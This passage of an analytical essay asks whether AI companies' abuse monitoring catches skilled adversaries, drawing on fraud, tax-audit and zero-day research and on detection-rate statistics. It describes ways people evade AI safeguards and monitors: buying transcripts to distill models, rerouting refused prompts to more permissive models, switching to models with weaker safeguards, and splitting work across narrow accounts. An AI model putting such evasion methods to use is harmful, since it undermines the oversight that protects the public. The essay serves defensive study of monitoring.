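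OpenAI has also been the target of a model-distillation campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, dates the earliest activity the company saw to the first week of July. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Skill and money didn't keep these adversaries hidden, probably because distillation on this scale needs an enormous number of exchanges. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The campaigns are good evidence that skill doesn't protect an adversary who needs many exchanges, but much weaker evidence about skilled adversaries who need only a few answers.

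Distillers can make themselves harder to detect by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought them from data vendors. Buying transcripts doesn't require a Claude account, so the buyer may have no account for Anthropic to flag. Anthropic doesn't say how it learned of the purchases, but SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation software. A company that bought transcripts and wrote its software without Claude might not have appeared in the report.

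Zhipu's case shows that safeguards on one model can change the records for others. The company gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Slips and tips

Many of the people in the September report were careless. The extortionist who exposed a server's address also exposed credentials for several Telegram bots and left a password in a proxy's code. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to disguise their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. A user who compiled dossiers on religious leaders mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state.

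It is tempting to conclude that carelessness got these people caught, but Anthropic rarely says so. It found the Iranian accounts through what it calls internal investigations, and used the disclosures to tie the accounts to their institutions. A slip that lets investigators name an operation may have played no part in finding it. For several of the cases, Anthropic gives at least a hint of what led to them or how long they had run:

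| Case | What led Anthropic to it | Known running time |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist who exposed a server | Not stated | One stolen key in use for about three weeks |
| Hacktivist | Not stated | A month on stolen keys |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Internal investigations | Not stated |
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | Not stated |
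| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Continuing investigations of influence operations | From mid-2025, end not stated |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Internal investigations | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Biology classifier blocked a request | Not stated; back within days of the ban |
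| Bird flu researcher | Not stated | Several weeks |

"Internal investigations" could begin with a classifier's flag, a manual search or an operator's mistake, so the phrase is little help in working out how an operation was caught. Tips are more informative, because they led to accounts that Anthropic had apparently not found itself. Two of the nine influence operations in the report came from tips. The one in the Central African Republic was directed by the Russian state, and its content aired daily on a radio station. The one in Kenya was a single person producing posts in batches of fifty, which reached no real audience. The Kenyan case suggests that skilled operators aren't the only ones who get past the monitors.

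### What the biology classifier let through

Anthropic's biology classifier is meant only to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Two of the accounts in the September report belonged to researchers who were designing or cataloguing toxins, largely with medical aims, though the same work could also yield poisons. The classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic says was by design. The company banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve.

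Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so they count as adversaries only because they evaded the regional limits. A researcher doing the same work from a supported country would not have given Anthropic this reason to ban the account. The published biology cases therefore overrepresent people in unsupported countries, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous their research is.

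The platform for virus researchers comes closest to a clear case of someone caught through a slip. It served dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions and hid their requests by using a service that keeps no data. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through the platform, so it seems to have reached Claude by a less hidden route. That request led them to the whole platform. After the ban, the developer changed the software so that prompts Claude was likely to refuse went to more permissive models.

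Anthropic concludes from these cases that overt malicious intent is often a sign that an actor is "not all that sophisticated", because sophisticated actors can make their requests look beneficial. This is very close to the argument about selection. Anthropic has also searched for activity that its classifiers don't flag. A sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could be put to harmful use. Anthropic had to be able to connect the activity with an institution, so the sweep would have missed anyone who had hidden that connection well.

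### Has AI given attackers anything new?

Companies also use their records to judge how much AI helps attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or new offensive capabilities. The people OpenAI had banned were using AI to do familiar work faster.

By then OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, but the new report's cyber section covered only three groups. All three had left traces that connected them with known hackers or criminals. Russian-speaking malware developers had posted evidence of their activity in a criminal group's Telegram channel. Some Korean-language users' work overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had already described. Someone in a Chinese-language group had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that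 had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI called that group's development work technically competent but unsophisticated.

The Korean-language users were more careful than the others in that each account stuck to one narrow kind of task, so no single account showed the whole project. OpenAI connected the accounts anyway, perhaps because many of them were active in the same short periods.

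The conclusion is a reasonable description of what OpenAI saw in these accounts, but a poor guide to attackers in general. A service is most likely to catch groups that leave such traces, and it may well have missed an attacker who had found a truly new use for the model. OpenAI also couldn't see what users did with the answers. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so users mostly asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere, the only place where anything new about the finished product would have appeared.

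These limits are easy to lose in retelling. OpenAI wrote about "the threat actors we banned", but CyberScoop dropped "we banned" in its headline, *OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools*.

A month later, Anthropic reported GTG-1002. Whether that contradicts OpenAI depends on how one defines a capability. Anthropic agrees that attackers' methods are mostly old, and wrote in September 2026 that none of its latest cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique. But it argues that the economics have changed, because AI now does work that used to require a team. Attackers have gained little if a capability is a technique, but the hacktivist who broke into 14 organisations has gained a great deal if it is what one person can get done in a month.

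OpenAI's later reports don't settle the question. The February 2026 report covers scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to recruit American officials, but contains no malware case. OpenAI found that AI content alone didn't determine whether an influence operation reached people. One user generated seven posts with a single prompt. The most successful got more than 150,000 views and the least got 57, apparently because the accounts that posted them had very different numbers of followers.

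OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese operations that attracted very little attention. One team had studied in detail how to keep its accounts safe from Facebook's detection systems, but it took almost no care to hide from OpenAI and asked ChatGPT to polish its reports on the subject.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a much more successful influence operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the company put a Russian campaign in Latin America in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6. This was the highest rating of any operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI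 didn't see them create campaign content with it. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI might have noticed very little of the campaign.

### Skilled adversaries, or only the ones who slipped?

GTG-20006, GTG-1002 and the distillation campaigns can support the optimistic view that companies do catch skilled adversaries. A more pessimistic reading, based on the exposed servers, the confessions to Claude and the paperwork, is that companies catch only those who make mistakes.

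Both readings are too easy to defend. The optimist counts the skilled adversaries in the log but can't tell from that count how many are missing. The pessimist can find a mistake in almost any case after the fact, because a caught adversary must have done something that a monitor or an investigator could notice. No case could prove the pessimist wrong unless people decide beforehand what counts as a mistake.

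The cases fit a different explanation somewhat better, that companies catch adversaries who depend heavily on the service, whether or not they are skilled. GTG-1002 had Claude carry out much of its intrusions, GTG-20006 used it at every stage, and Alibaba sent it millions of requests a day, so all three gave monitors a lot of activity to examine. But part of this pattern may arise because companies are more likely to publish cases that left a detailed trail.

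Companies could do a lot to settle the question by publishing a few more facts about each case:

- the first signal that led to it, and whether that signal depended on a mistake by the operator;
- the dates of the first violation, the first flag and the ban;
- if the lead came from outside, whether the company's own monitors had already flagged the account;
- a grade for how well the adversary hid from the company, separate from the grade for technical skill.

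Guru and colleagues already grade attempts to evade detection, but they give no separate results for them.

It would be especially useful to know which groups a company had flagged before it received an outside lead. Suppose that victims, security firms or other AI companies identify twenty skilled groups, and that Anthropic then finds all twenty among its users. That would support the optimist if Anthropic's monitors had already flagged sixteen of them, and the pessimist if they had flagged only two, both after an obvious blunder. GTG-20006 could be the first group on such a list. Microsoft described one of the group's methods in July 2026, and Anthropic presumably knows whether it had flagged the group's accounts before then.

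## What turned up when other fields looked for what they had missed?

AI companies haven't published the comparison that would show how many skilled groups they miss. People who study corporate fraud, tax evasion and software flaws have worked on this problem longer, and each field has at some point been able to check for cases missing from its records. All three found that they had been missing a lot. Only the tax researchers have good evidence on whether they had missed sophisticated cases more often than others.

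### Corporate fraud after the fall of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent. The scandal destroyed Andersen, and its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for similar fraud. Economists later used this as a natural experiment, because Andersen's former clients had suddenly come under much more scrutiny than other companies, for reasons unrelated to anything most of them had done.

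The Arthur Andersen study starts from a rule of probability:

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F)

F stands for a company committing fraud. Pr(F) is the prevalence of fraud, Pr(caught | F) is the detection rate, and Pr(F, caught) is the share of all companies that commit fraud and get caught. Only the last of these can be counted directly. If it is 3 percent and the detection rate is 30 percent, then 10 percent of companies commit fraud.

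Andersen's former clients make it possible to estimate the detection rate, assuming that they had been as likely to commit fraud as other companies and that all their frauds came to light after Andersen collapsed. The share of former clients caught then equals the true prevalence of fraud. Dividing the share of other companies caught by that figure gives the detection rate under normal scrutiny.

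The economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds. They used four measures of fraud and compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. The percentages below follow from the totals and ratios they report:

| Measure of fraud | Caught, former Andersen clients | Caught, other companies | Detection rate |
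|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 14.4% | 4.9% | 0.34 |
| All alleged securities fraud | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.52 |

Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. The top row, for example, compares about 7 companies with about 14. The economists' best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which implies that about two frauds in three went undetected. This estimate pools the first two measures because new auditors were well placed to find those kinds of misconduct.

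This rate, applied to the frauds that came to light from 1998 to 2005, implies that about 10 percent of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 percent were misreporting their accounts in some way. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because companies nearly always settle such cases out of court and nobody proves that they meant to deceive.

### Were Andersen's clients typical, and did everything come out?

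The economists compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were more dishonest. Four of the measures counted exposed frauds, which is weak evidence because a lax auditor would have exposed fewer of them. But the other four came from statistical models designed to detect signs of manipulation in a company's published accounts, and these were no higher for Andersen's clients either.

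From 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, former Andersen clients were caught about as often as other companies. They would probably have kept getting caught more often if they had simply been more dishonest, and they should have been caught less often if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway.

The assumption that every fraud came to light is certainly too strong, so 0.33 is an upper bound on the detection rate. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and fraud would be more common than the study estimates. Other companies also came under more scrutiny after Enron, which again makes the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

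The method misses frauds that even a suspicious new auditor can't find, because they appear in neither group's count. For example, the auction house Sotheby's had fixed prices with its rival Christie's and failed to tell its shareholders that its revenue depended on this. A new auditor would have had trouble discovering that from the accounts. So the estimate of one-third applies to the frauds that determined investigators were able to find, and it may leave out the best-hidden ones.

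The undetected frauds weren't necessarily the worst ones. To estimate the total cost of fraud, the economists used earlier research that put the loss at 25 percent of a company's share value for a detected fraud and about 11 percent for an undetected one. Undetected frauds make up two-thirds of the cases but, on those figures, slightly less than half of the cost. The lower figure doesn't show that undetected frauds were smaller, because almost all of the 25 percent is damage to the company's reputation when the fraud becomes public. An undetected fraud avoids most of that damage, however serious it is.

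### Random audits that missed the richest evaders

Tax authorities can audit people at random instead of waiting for a scandal. Online services use the same method to measure prevalence, and in both cases it misses violations that reviewers don't recognise. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) examined how much this weakness matters for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They had data on 105,167 taxpayers whom the IRS had audited at random for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including about 12,000 from the top 1 percent of earners.

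The auditors found that Americans had failed to report 4.0 percent of their true income overall. The rate they detected was 4 to 5 percent for most income groups, but only 0.6 percent for the top 0.01 percent of earners.

The IRS's ordinary audits suggest more evasion among the top 0.01 percent than its random audits did. The agency chooses most ordinary audits because it expects to find something, and each year it audited about 17 percent of this group. Those audits turned up $967 million a year in additional tax, which is at least 1.2 percent of what the group owed, even if everyone the IRS didn't audit was honest. The random audits implied that the group was evading less than 0.05 percent.

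A crackdown on offshore accounts gave the researchers a more direct test. From 2008 the American government forced foreign banks to hand over records and offered lower penalties to people who came forward. Tens of thousands of people came forward or began declaring accounts in tax havens for the first time. Of those who first declared such accounts between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been randomly audited, and auditors had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases.

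For most of those 187, auditors hadn't been checking foreign accounts specifically. They did little better when they did check 41 of the first-time declarers and 98 people who later joined the disclosure programme, again flagging fewer than five in each group.

This test has its own selection effect, because anyone whose hidden account was found in a random audit would have had to start declaring it and so would not have appeared among the later disclosures. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample. Auditors had found undeclared accounts for a far smaller share of high earners than the share who later came forward, which was nearly 7 percent in the top 0.01 percent.

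### Businesses the auditors didn't open

The other large gap was in pass-through businesses, the American term for partnerships and a type of company called an S corporation. These businesses don't pay corporate income tax. Instead, their owners declare the profits on their personal tax returns. An auditor could check that an owner had copied the right figure from the business's paperwork, but usually didn't examine whether the business had calculated that figure honestly. Almost half of the income reported by the highest earners came through such businesses.

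The random audits of individuals found less than 5 percent of pass-through business income unreported. But in a separate random programme, the IRS directly audited 4,515 S corporation tax returns for 2003 and 2004 and found that the companies had failed to report 19.5 percent of their net income.

Guyton and colleagues suspect that even these audits missed a lot. The auditors typically found about 15 percent of income unreported at large S corporations, but only about 5 percent when the owner was in the top 0.1 percent. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were the most likely to have used a scheme in which a business pays "insurance premiums" to an offshore insurer with the same owner and deducts them from its taxable income. The IRS considers many such arrangements abusive.

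Nobody knows exactly how much income these methods hid, so the researchers calculated three scenarios. The scenarios differ in their assumptions, including the amount of American wealth in tax havens ($750 billion to $1.5 trillion) and the share of pass-through business income that owners hid (19.5 to 26 percent).

| | Random audits alone | Low scenario | Benchmark | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
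| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of the top 1%'s own income that went unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The correction therefore raises the top 1 percent's share of unreported income by between 9 and 33 percentage points.

These figures also give a rough estimate of d1/d2, the detection rate for sophisticated adversaries divided by the rate for everyone else, which determines how distorted a record is. In the audit record, the odds that an unreported dollar belonged to the top 1 percent were 11.4 to 88.6, or about 0.13. In the benchmark scenario, the true odds were 33 to 67, or about 0.49. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.26, so auditors were about a quarter as likely to find a dollar hidden by the top 1 percent as a dollar hidden by anyone else.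 The ratio is about a half in the low scenario and a sixth in the high one. The estimate leaves out other kinds of evasion that the auditors missed, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind each scenario.

### Who pays to hide?

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by extending a standard model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972. In the original model, a taxpayer weighs the money saved by evading against the risk of an audit and a penalty. In the extended model, the taxpayer can also make an audit less likely to uncover the evasion by paying a fixed cost, for instance to set up a shell company.

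Suppose hiding costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of getting caught from 20 percent to 2 percent. Anyone caught has to pay the tax plus a penalty of the same size. Hiding then reduces the expected loss by 36 percent of the tax evaded (18 percent of twice the tax). On average, that saves $3,600 for someone who evades $10,000, which is less than hiding costs, and $360,000 for someone who evades $1 million. Hiding becomes worthwhile at about $139,000 of evaded tax.

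More auditing can make hiding more attractive, but only if the extra audits can't detect the concealment. If the risk without hiding doubles to 40 percent while the risk with hiding stays at 2 percent, the threshold falls to about $66,000. The IRS audited rich people more often than others, which gave them more reason to hide, and they also had more money to do it with.

The model predicts that the people with the most at stake will hide best, regardless of skill. On AI services, that would mean spy agencies with a year's work to lose, rather than scammers who can easily replace a banned account. But the model fits these services less well when hiding takes effort every time. An attacker who must break each task into innocent-looking pieces spends extra time on every request, so a heavy user may find hiding too time-consuming even when the stakes are high.

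### How firm is the tax correction?

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who in 2021 published a comment on an early version of the study, put the top 1 percent's share of unreported income lower, at about 18 percent, and assume it has stayed constant. They argue that audit data support their figure, because they calibrated their simulation to such data. Guyton and colleagues reply that the audit data miss most offshore and pass-through evasion, so a simulation calibrated to them will miss it too.

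Both sides also have to account for other income that the auditors missed. The IRS estimates it with a statistical method that compares stricter and more lenient auditors, which the next section explains. This raises estimated unreported income from about 4 to about 11 percent of the total, but it doesn't show which income groups account for the increase. With that evasion included, Guyton and colleagues put the top 1 percent's share between 21.9 and 39.4 percent. The bottom of that range isn't far above Auten and Splinter's 18 percent. The evidence that random audits missed sophisticated evasion is much stronger than the evidence about how much they missed.

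Some of what the auditors missed may not have been evasion. Rich taxpayers often use arrangements whose legality is unclear, and those in the top 0.01 percent dispute more than half of the additional tax that auditors recommend, while taxpayers in the bottom 90 percent dispute 10 to 20 percent of it. The study counts both intentional and unintentional errors, and it generally uses the auditors' interpretation of the law.

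Guyton and colleagues stress that the failures came from the audit procedures used from 2006 to 2013, not from random auditing itself. The auditors followed standard procedures for individual taxpayers, without the specialists the IRS uses for very wealthy people. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts in 2014, so auditors now have information that earlier auditors lacked.

### Zero-days: counting the attacks that failed to stay secret

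A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, so no fix exists. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has tracked the publicly known cases since 2014. Maddie Stone, a team member, analysed the 20 cases detected in 2019, hoping to learn which flaws and techniques attackers preferred. Her main conclusion, published in July 2020, was that defenders were so bad at detecting zero-days, and their data so biased, that she couldn't draw significant conclusions about attackers.

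Eleven of the 20 flaws were in Microsoft products and only three were in phone software, although billions of people use phones and phone exploits sold for at least twice as much as comparable desktop exploits. Stone thought the most likely explanation was that security firms had spent decades building detection tools for Windows, while phones are closed systems that outsiders can hardly inspect. The one Android case was discovered through documents, and no one had found a sample of the exploit.

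The same doubt applied to the types of flaw. About 63 percent involved memory corruption, in which a program reads from or writes to the wrong part of a computer's memory. These flaws have changed little over the decades, so defenders know what to look for, whereas flaws in a program's logic are each different and harder to spot. Attackers may have preferred memory corruption, but the data couldn't distinguish that from defenders being better at catching it.

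The number of detected zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, attributed most of the increase to better detection and more disclosure rather than to more attacks. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting a zero-day doubled from 10 to 20, and software makers found 17 in their own products, up from 5. Apple and Google's Android team also began to state in their security notices when attackers were already using a flaw. Without those statements, the public would probably not have known about 12 of the 58.

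The 12 cases are the strongest evidence, since they account for more than a third of the increase and would have been missing under the old disclosure rules. The other figures are less decisive, because more people would also have found zero-days if attacks had increased. Stone thought attackers' interest in zero-days had been growing steadily, but too slowly to explain the jump. Mandiant counted 80 zero-days for the same year, against a previous record of 32 in 2019, so the size of the increase also depends on whose count is used.

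A fall in the number of zero-days counted is just as hard to interpret. Google (2023) counted 41 in 2022 and noted that new defences in web browsers might have pushed attackers towards other targets. If defenders detect a smaller share of attacks on those targets, the count would fall even if the attacks continued.

### Do attackers use old tricks, or do defenders only recognise old tricks?

Stone found only two of the 58 zero-days from 2021 impressive, although zero-days have a reputation as the most advanced form of attack. Those two were part of one attack on Apple devices, which built a small working computer out of the instructions in an image format. Most of the others resembled flaws that researchers had already described in public.

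Stone took this partly as a sign that attackers didn't need to invent anything, but she also asked whether defenders were seeing familiar patterns because those were the ones they knew how to detect. Public research suggested that old techniques did still work most of the time, but she would have expected a few more surprises among 58 cases. Some obvious targets were also almost absent, with Project Zero recording only two zero-days in messaging apps and none in cloud services since mid-2014. Stone (2021), in *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation*, calls every detected zero-day "the failure case for attackers", so a collection of detected zero-days includes only attackers' failures.

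Google's more recent figures come with similar warnings. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but they count only cases that someone detected and disclosed. The 2025 total includes 14 flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, which they think is probably an undercount because security tools often can't run on those devices.

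Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the total, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues credit better browser security but add that attackers have become more careful, which may have hidden some cases. Hidden cases could also affect their figures on who the attackers were. For the first time, in 2025, they attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to state espionage groups, even though those companies had been putting more effort into secrecy.

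The count can also change when investigators recover more of each attack. The number of known flaws in phone operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete attacks. A phone attack often chains several flaws together, so an investigator who reconstructs the whole chain adds three or more zero-days to the list, instead of the one that a fragment would add.

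### How long did zero-days stay hidden?

To find out how long attackers used a flaw before anyone noticed, investigators need records from before they knew what to look for. The security company Symantec had such records because, with customers' consent, it had logged the program files that people downloaded on 11 million computers, whether or not the files looked suspicious. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) took flaws that had since become public, identified files that Symantec's antivirus software linked to attacks using those flaws, and searched the old logs for the earliest appearance of each file.

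They found 18 flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Eleven had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of about eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. The average is probably too low, because the logs began in February 2008. For a flaw disclosed in December 2008, they could show at most ten months of earlier attacks, even if attackers had been using it for longer.

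For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. But the flaw that stayed hidden longest, one of several that the Stuxnet worm exploited, was linked to files on about 1.5 million computers before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras matched files by malware family, so some of those files may have been earlier versions of the same malware that didn't yet use the flaw. If the figure is even roughly right, a flaw can be widely exploited and still not be discovered quickly.

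The automated search uncovered cases that Symantec's analysts had overlooked, but it found only seven of the 31 zero-days they had already reported for those years (the yearly figures in the paper add up to 43). Most of the zero-day exploits it missed were polymorphic, meaning that the file changes from copy to copy, so a search for an identical file fails. It also missed attacks hidden in documents, because the logs covered only programs, and it could easily miss attacks on a handful of organisations.

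### Much missed, or the sophisticated missed more?

The Arthur Andersen study shows that ordinary scrutiny missed most frauds, but the economists didn't grade the frauds by how well hidden they were. The only hint in the study's figures is that extra scrutiny roughly tripled the rate at which companies had to correct their accounts, but only doubled the rate of SEC enforcement, which usually involves more serious misconduct. Ordinary scrutiny may therefore have missed minor misreporting more often than serious fraud. But the SEC can't pursue every case it learns about, so the difference may reflect its budget more than what companies managed to hide.

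The zero-day figures show that a record can reflect where defenders look as much as what attackers do. They are weaker evidence that skill helps attackers avoid detection. Expensive phone exploits rarely appeared in the record, as we would expect if the best attackers escape most often, but even a clumsy attack on a phone would have been hard to see from outside. The attacks that Bilge and Dumitras missed are better evidence that concealment works, though only against one search.

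The tax study comes closest to testing whether a monitor is more likely to miss sophisticated adversaries than others. Its list of likely evaders came mostly from pressure on banks and from people's own disclosures, and the researchers could check what earlier audits of some of those people had found. By contrast, the new auditors at Andersen's former clients were more motivated than their predecessors but still relied on reading accounts. An outside source of names can reveal violations that the usual reviewers would not have found even with more effort.

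But the evaders in the tax study could mostly buy their sophistication. Guyton and colleagues looked at 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion and found that at least 78 percent involved a shell company, a trust or something similar between the owner and the money. Owners could pay banks and lawyers to set these up, so the study is evidence about concealment and high stakes, not about technical skill. Adversaries on AI services can buy concealment too, as Alibaba did when it reached Claude through proxy services.

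## Can a monitor's real detection rate be estimated?

Researchers studying offshore tax evasion could check old audits against a list of people who later disclosed hidden accounts. A service that polices abuse seldom gets such a list, so it has to use evidence it can produce itself to estimate what its monitor misses. There are several ways to do this, and most work reasonably well for careless adversaries. The detection rate for careful adversaries is harder to estimate, but the service needs it as a separate figure to tell how distorted its log is.

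### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct method is to have people review a random sample of the activity that the monitor didn't flag. Suppose a monitor has caught 800 violations, and reviewers who read one in every thousand unflagged conversations find two more. Each of the two represents about a thousand, so the monitor probably missed about 2,000, and its detection rate is 800 out of 2,800, or 29 percent. But because this estimate is based on only two cases, its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 240 missed violations to about 7,200, which corresponds to detection rates from 77 percent down to 10 percent.

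Reviewers often find no violations in a random sample of unflagged conversations, but that result still limits how common violations can be among them. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are violating, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1−p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of n conversations therefore gives 95 percent confidence that prevalence among the unflagged is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

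If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no violations, the prevalence could still be 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 violations in 100 million conversations. If the monitor has caught 1,000, the sample shows only that its detection rate is at least 25 percent. To show that the rate is at least 90 percent, the service would have to rule out more than 111 missed violations, which requires a sample of about 2.7 million conversations with no violations. Reading them at one minute each would take 45,000 hours.

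For rare but serious harms, TSPA suggests stratification. The service divides its activity into groups, samples each separately and weights the results by group size. Reviewers can then read more of the conversations that scored just below the monitor's threshold, where violations are more likely. This saves a lot of effort if the adversaries' conversations score in that range. But an adversary who has learned to look ordinary will be in the large remaining group, where reviewers read the smallest share of conversations.

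Counting the violations in a sample also doesn't measure how much each one matters. The IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax* (2024) warns that if a few very rich people account for most of the evasion in their group, a small sample may include none of them. Likewise, the 3,000 missed conversations might all be spam, or a few might belong to a spy agency.

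The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise one in ten, the limit rises from 3,000 to 30,000, and if they recognise none, the clean sample sets no limit. Guyton and colleagues found that the IRS's random audits detected almost no evasion through offshore accounts. On an AI service, each conversation may also be innocent on its own. The Korean-language users whom OpenAI banned used each account for one narrow task, so a reviewer who read a whole account would still have seen only part of the project.

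A service can check its reviewers by giving some of their cases to people with better information. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) reports that the IRS did this in 1976. After the standard audits, other examiners rechecked some of the returns using taxpayer records that auditors didn't normally have, and found considerable evasion that the auditors had missed. From this and some smaller studies, the IRS calculated multipliers for estimating total evasion from what auditors find, ranging from 1.0 to 3.28 for different items on the return. A multiplier of 3.28 means that auditors found about 30 percent of the evasion.

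An AI company could do the same by giving a second team the payment details, linked accounts and outside intelligence for a small part of the sample. The corrected estimate would still leave out anything the second team couldn't recognise.

### Comparing two monitors

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method is called capture–recapture. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the formula for the total:

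N = n1·n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of individuals in both. A service can use two monitors instead of two catches. Suppose one monitor finds 200 real violators and the other finds 150, with 60 in common. The first monitor caught 60 of the second one's 150, so its estimated detection rate is 40 percent, and the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. Together the monitors found 290 different violators, so they both missed an estimated 210.

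The formula is accurate if the monitors are independent, meaning that a violator caught by one is neither more nor less likely to be caught by the other. This fails if some adversaries are hard for any monitor to catch. Suppose there are 400 careless adversaries and 100 careful ones:

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance that each monitor catches them | 50% | 2% | |
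| Caught by the first monitor | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| Caught by the second monitor | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| Caught by both | 100 | 0.04 | about 100 |

The estimate is 202 × 202 / 100, or about 408, but the true number is 500. The estimate is only eight more than the number of careless adversaries, 400, so it leaves out nearly all of the 100 careful ones. Each monitor also appears to catch about 50 percent of adversaries, although it really caught about 40 percent.

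The size of the error depends on how far the two monitors find the same adversaries difficult. If a and b are the chances that the first and second monitors catch a given adversary, then in a large population

estimate / true total = (average of a × average of b) / average of (a × b)

In the example, the ratio is 0.404 × 0.404 / 0.200, or 0.82. When the same people are hard for both monitors to catch, the ratio is below 1 and the estimate is too low.

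Monitors that specialise in different kinds of abuse produce the opposite error. Suppose 250 of the 500 adversaries write malware and 250 commit fraud. One monitor catches half of the malware group and a tenth of the fraud group, and the other does the reverse. Each catches 150 adversaries, but only 25 are caught by both, so the formula gives a total of 900 instead of 500.

Estimating the number of careful adversaries separately would usually fail. The expected number caught by both monitors is 0.04, so 96 percent of the time there would be none, and the formula would divide by zero. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) shows that one could estimate the total by knowing how the chance of capture varies across the population, but a service that knew this would already have the detection rates it is looking for.

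Bilge and Dumitras's search for zero-days allows a rough calculation with real data. Their search found 18, analysts had already reported 31 for the same years, and seven were in both sets. The formula gives an estimated total of about 80 zero-days, compared with the 42 actually found. That may be too high, because analysts could find attacks hidden in documents and the search couldn't. It may also be too low, because both could easily miss attacks on a handful of organisations.

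Using more than two lists helps somewhat, because statisticians can then allow for links between lists, for example that the police and local authorities tend to meet the same victims. The British Home Office used five lists, kept by police, charities and others, to estimate that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The lists named 2,744 different people, only 221 of whom were on more than one list, so the estimate depends heavily on those 221.

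They still have to assume something about how the people on no list differ from those on at least one list. As Binette and Steorts stress, the data can't test that assumption. Nearly two centuries ago, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet recommended the method for censuses, then abandoned it after a critic questioned its assumptions.

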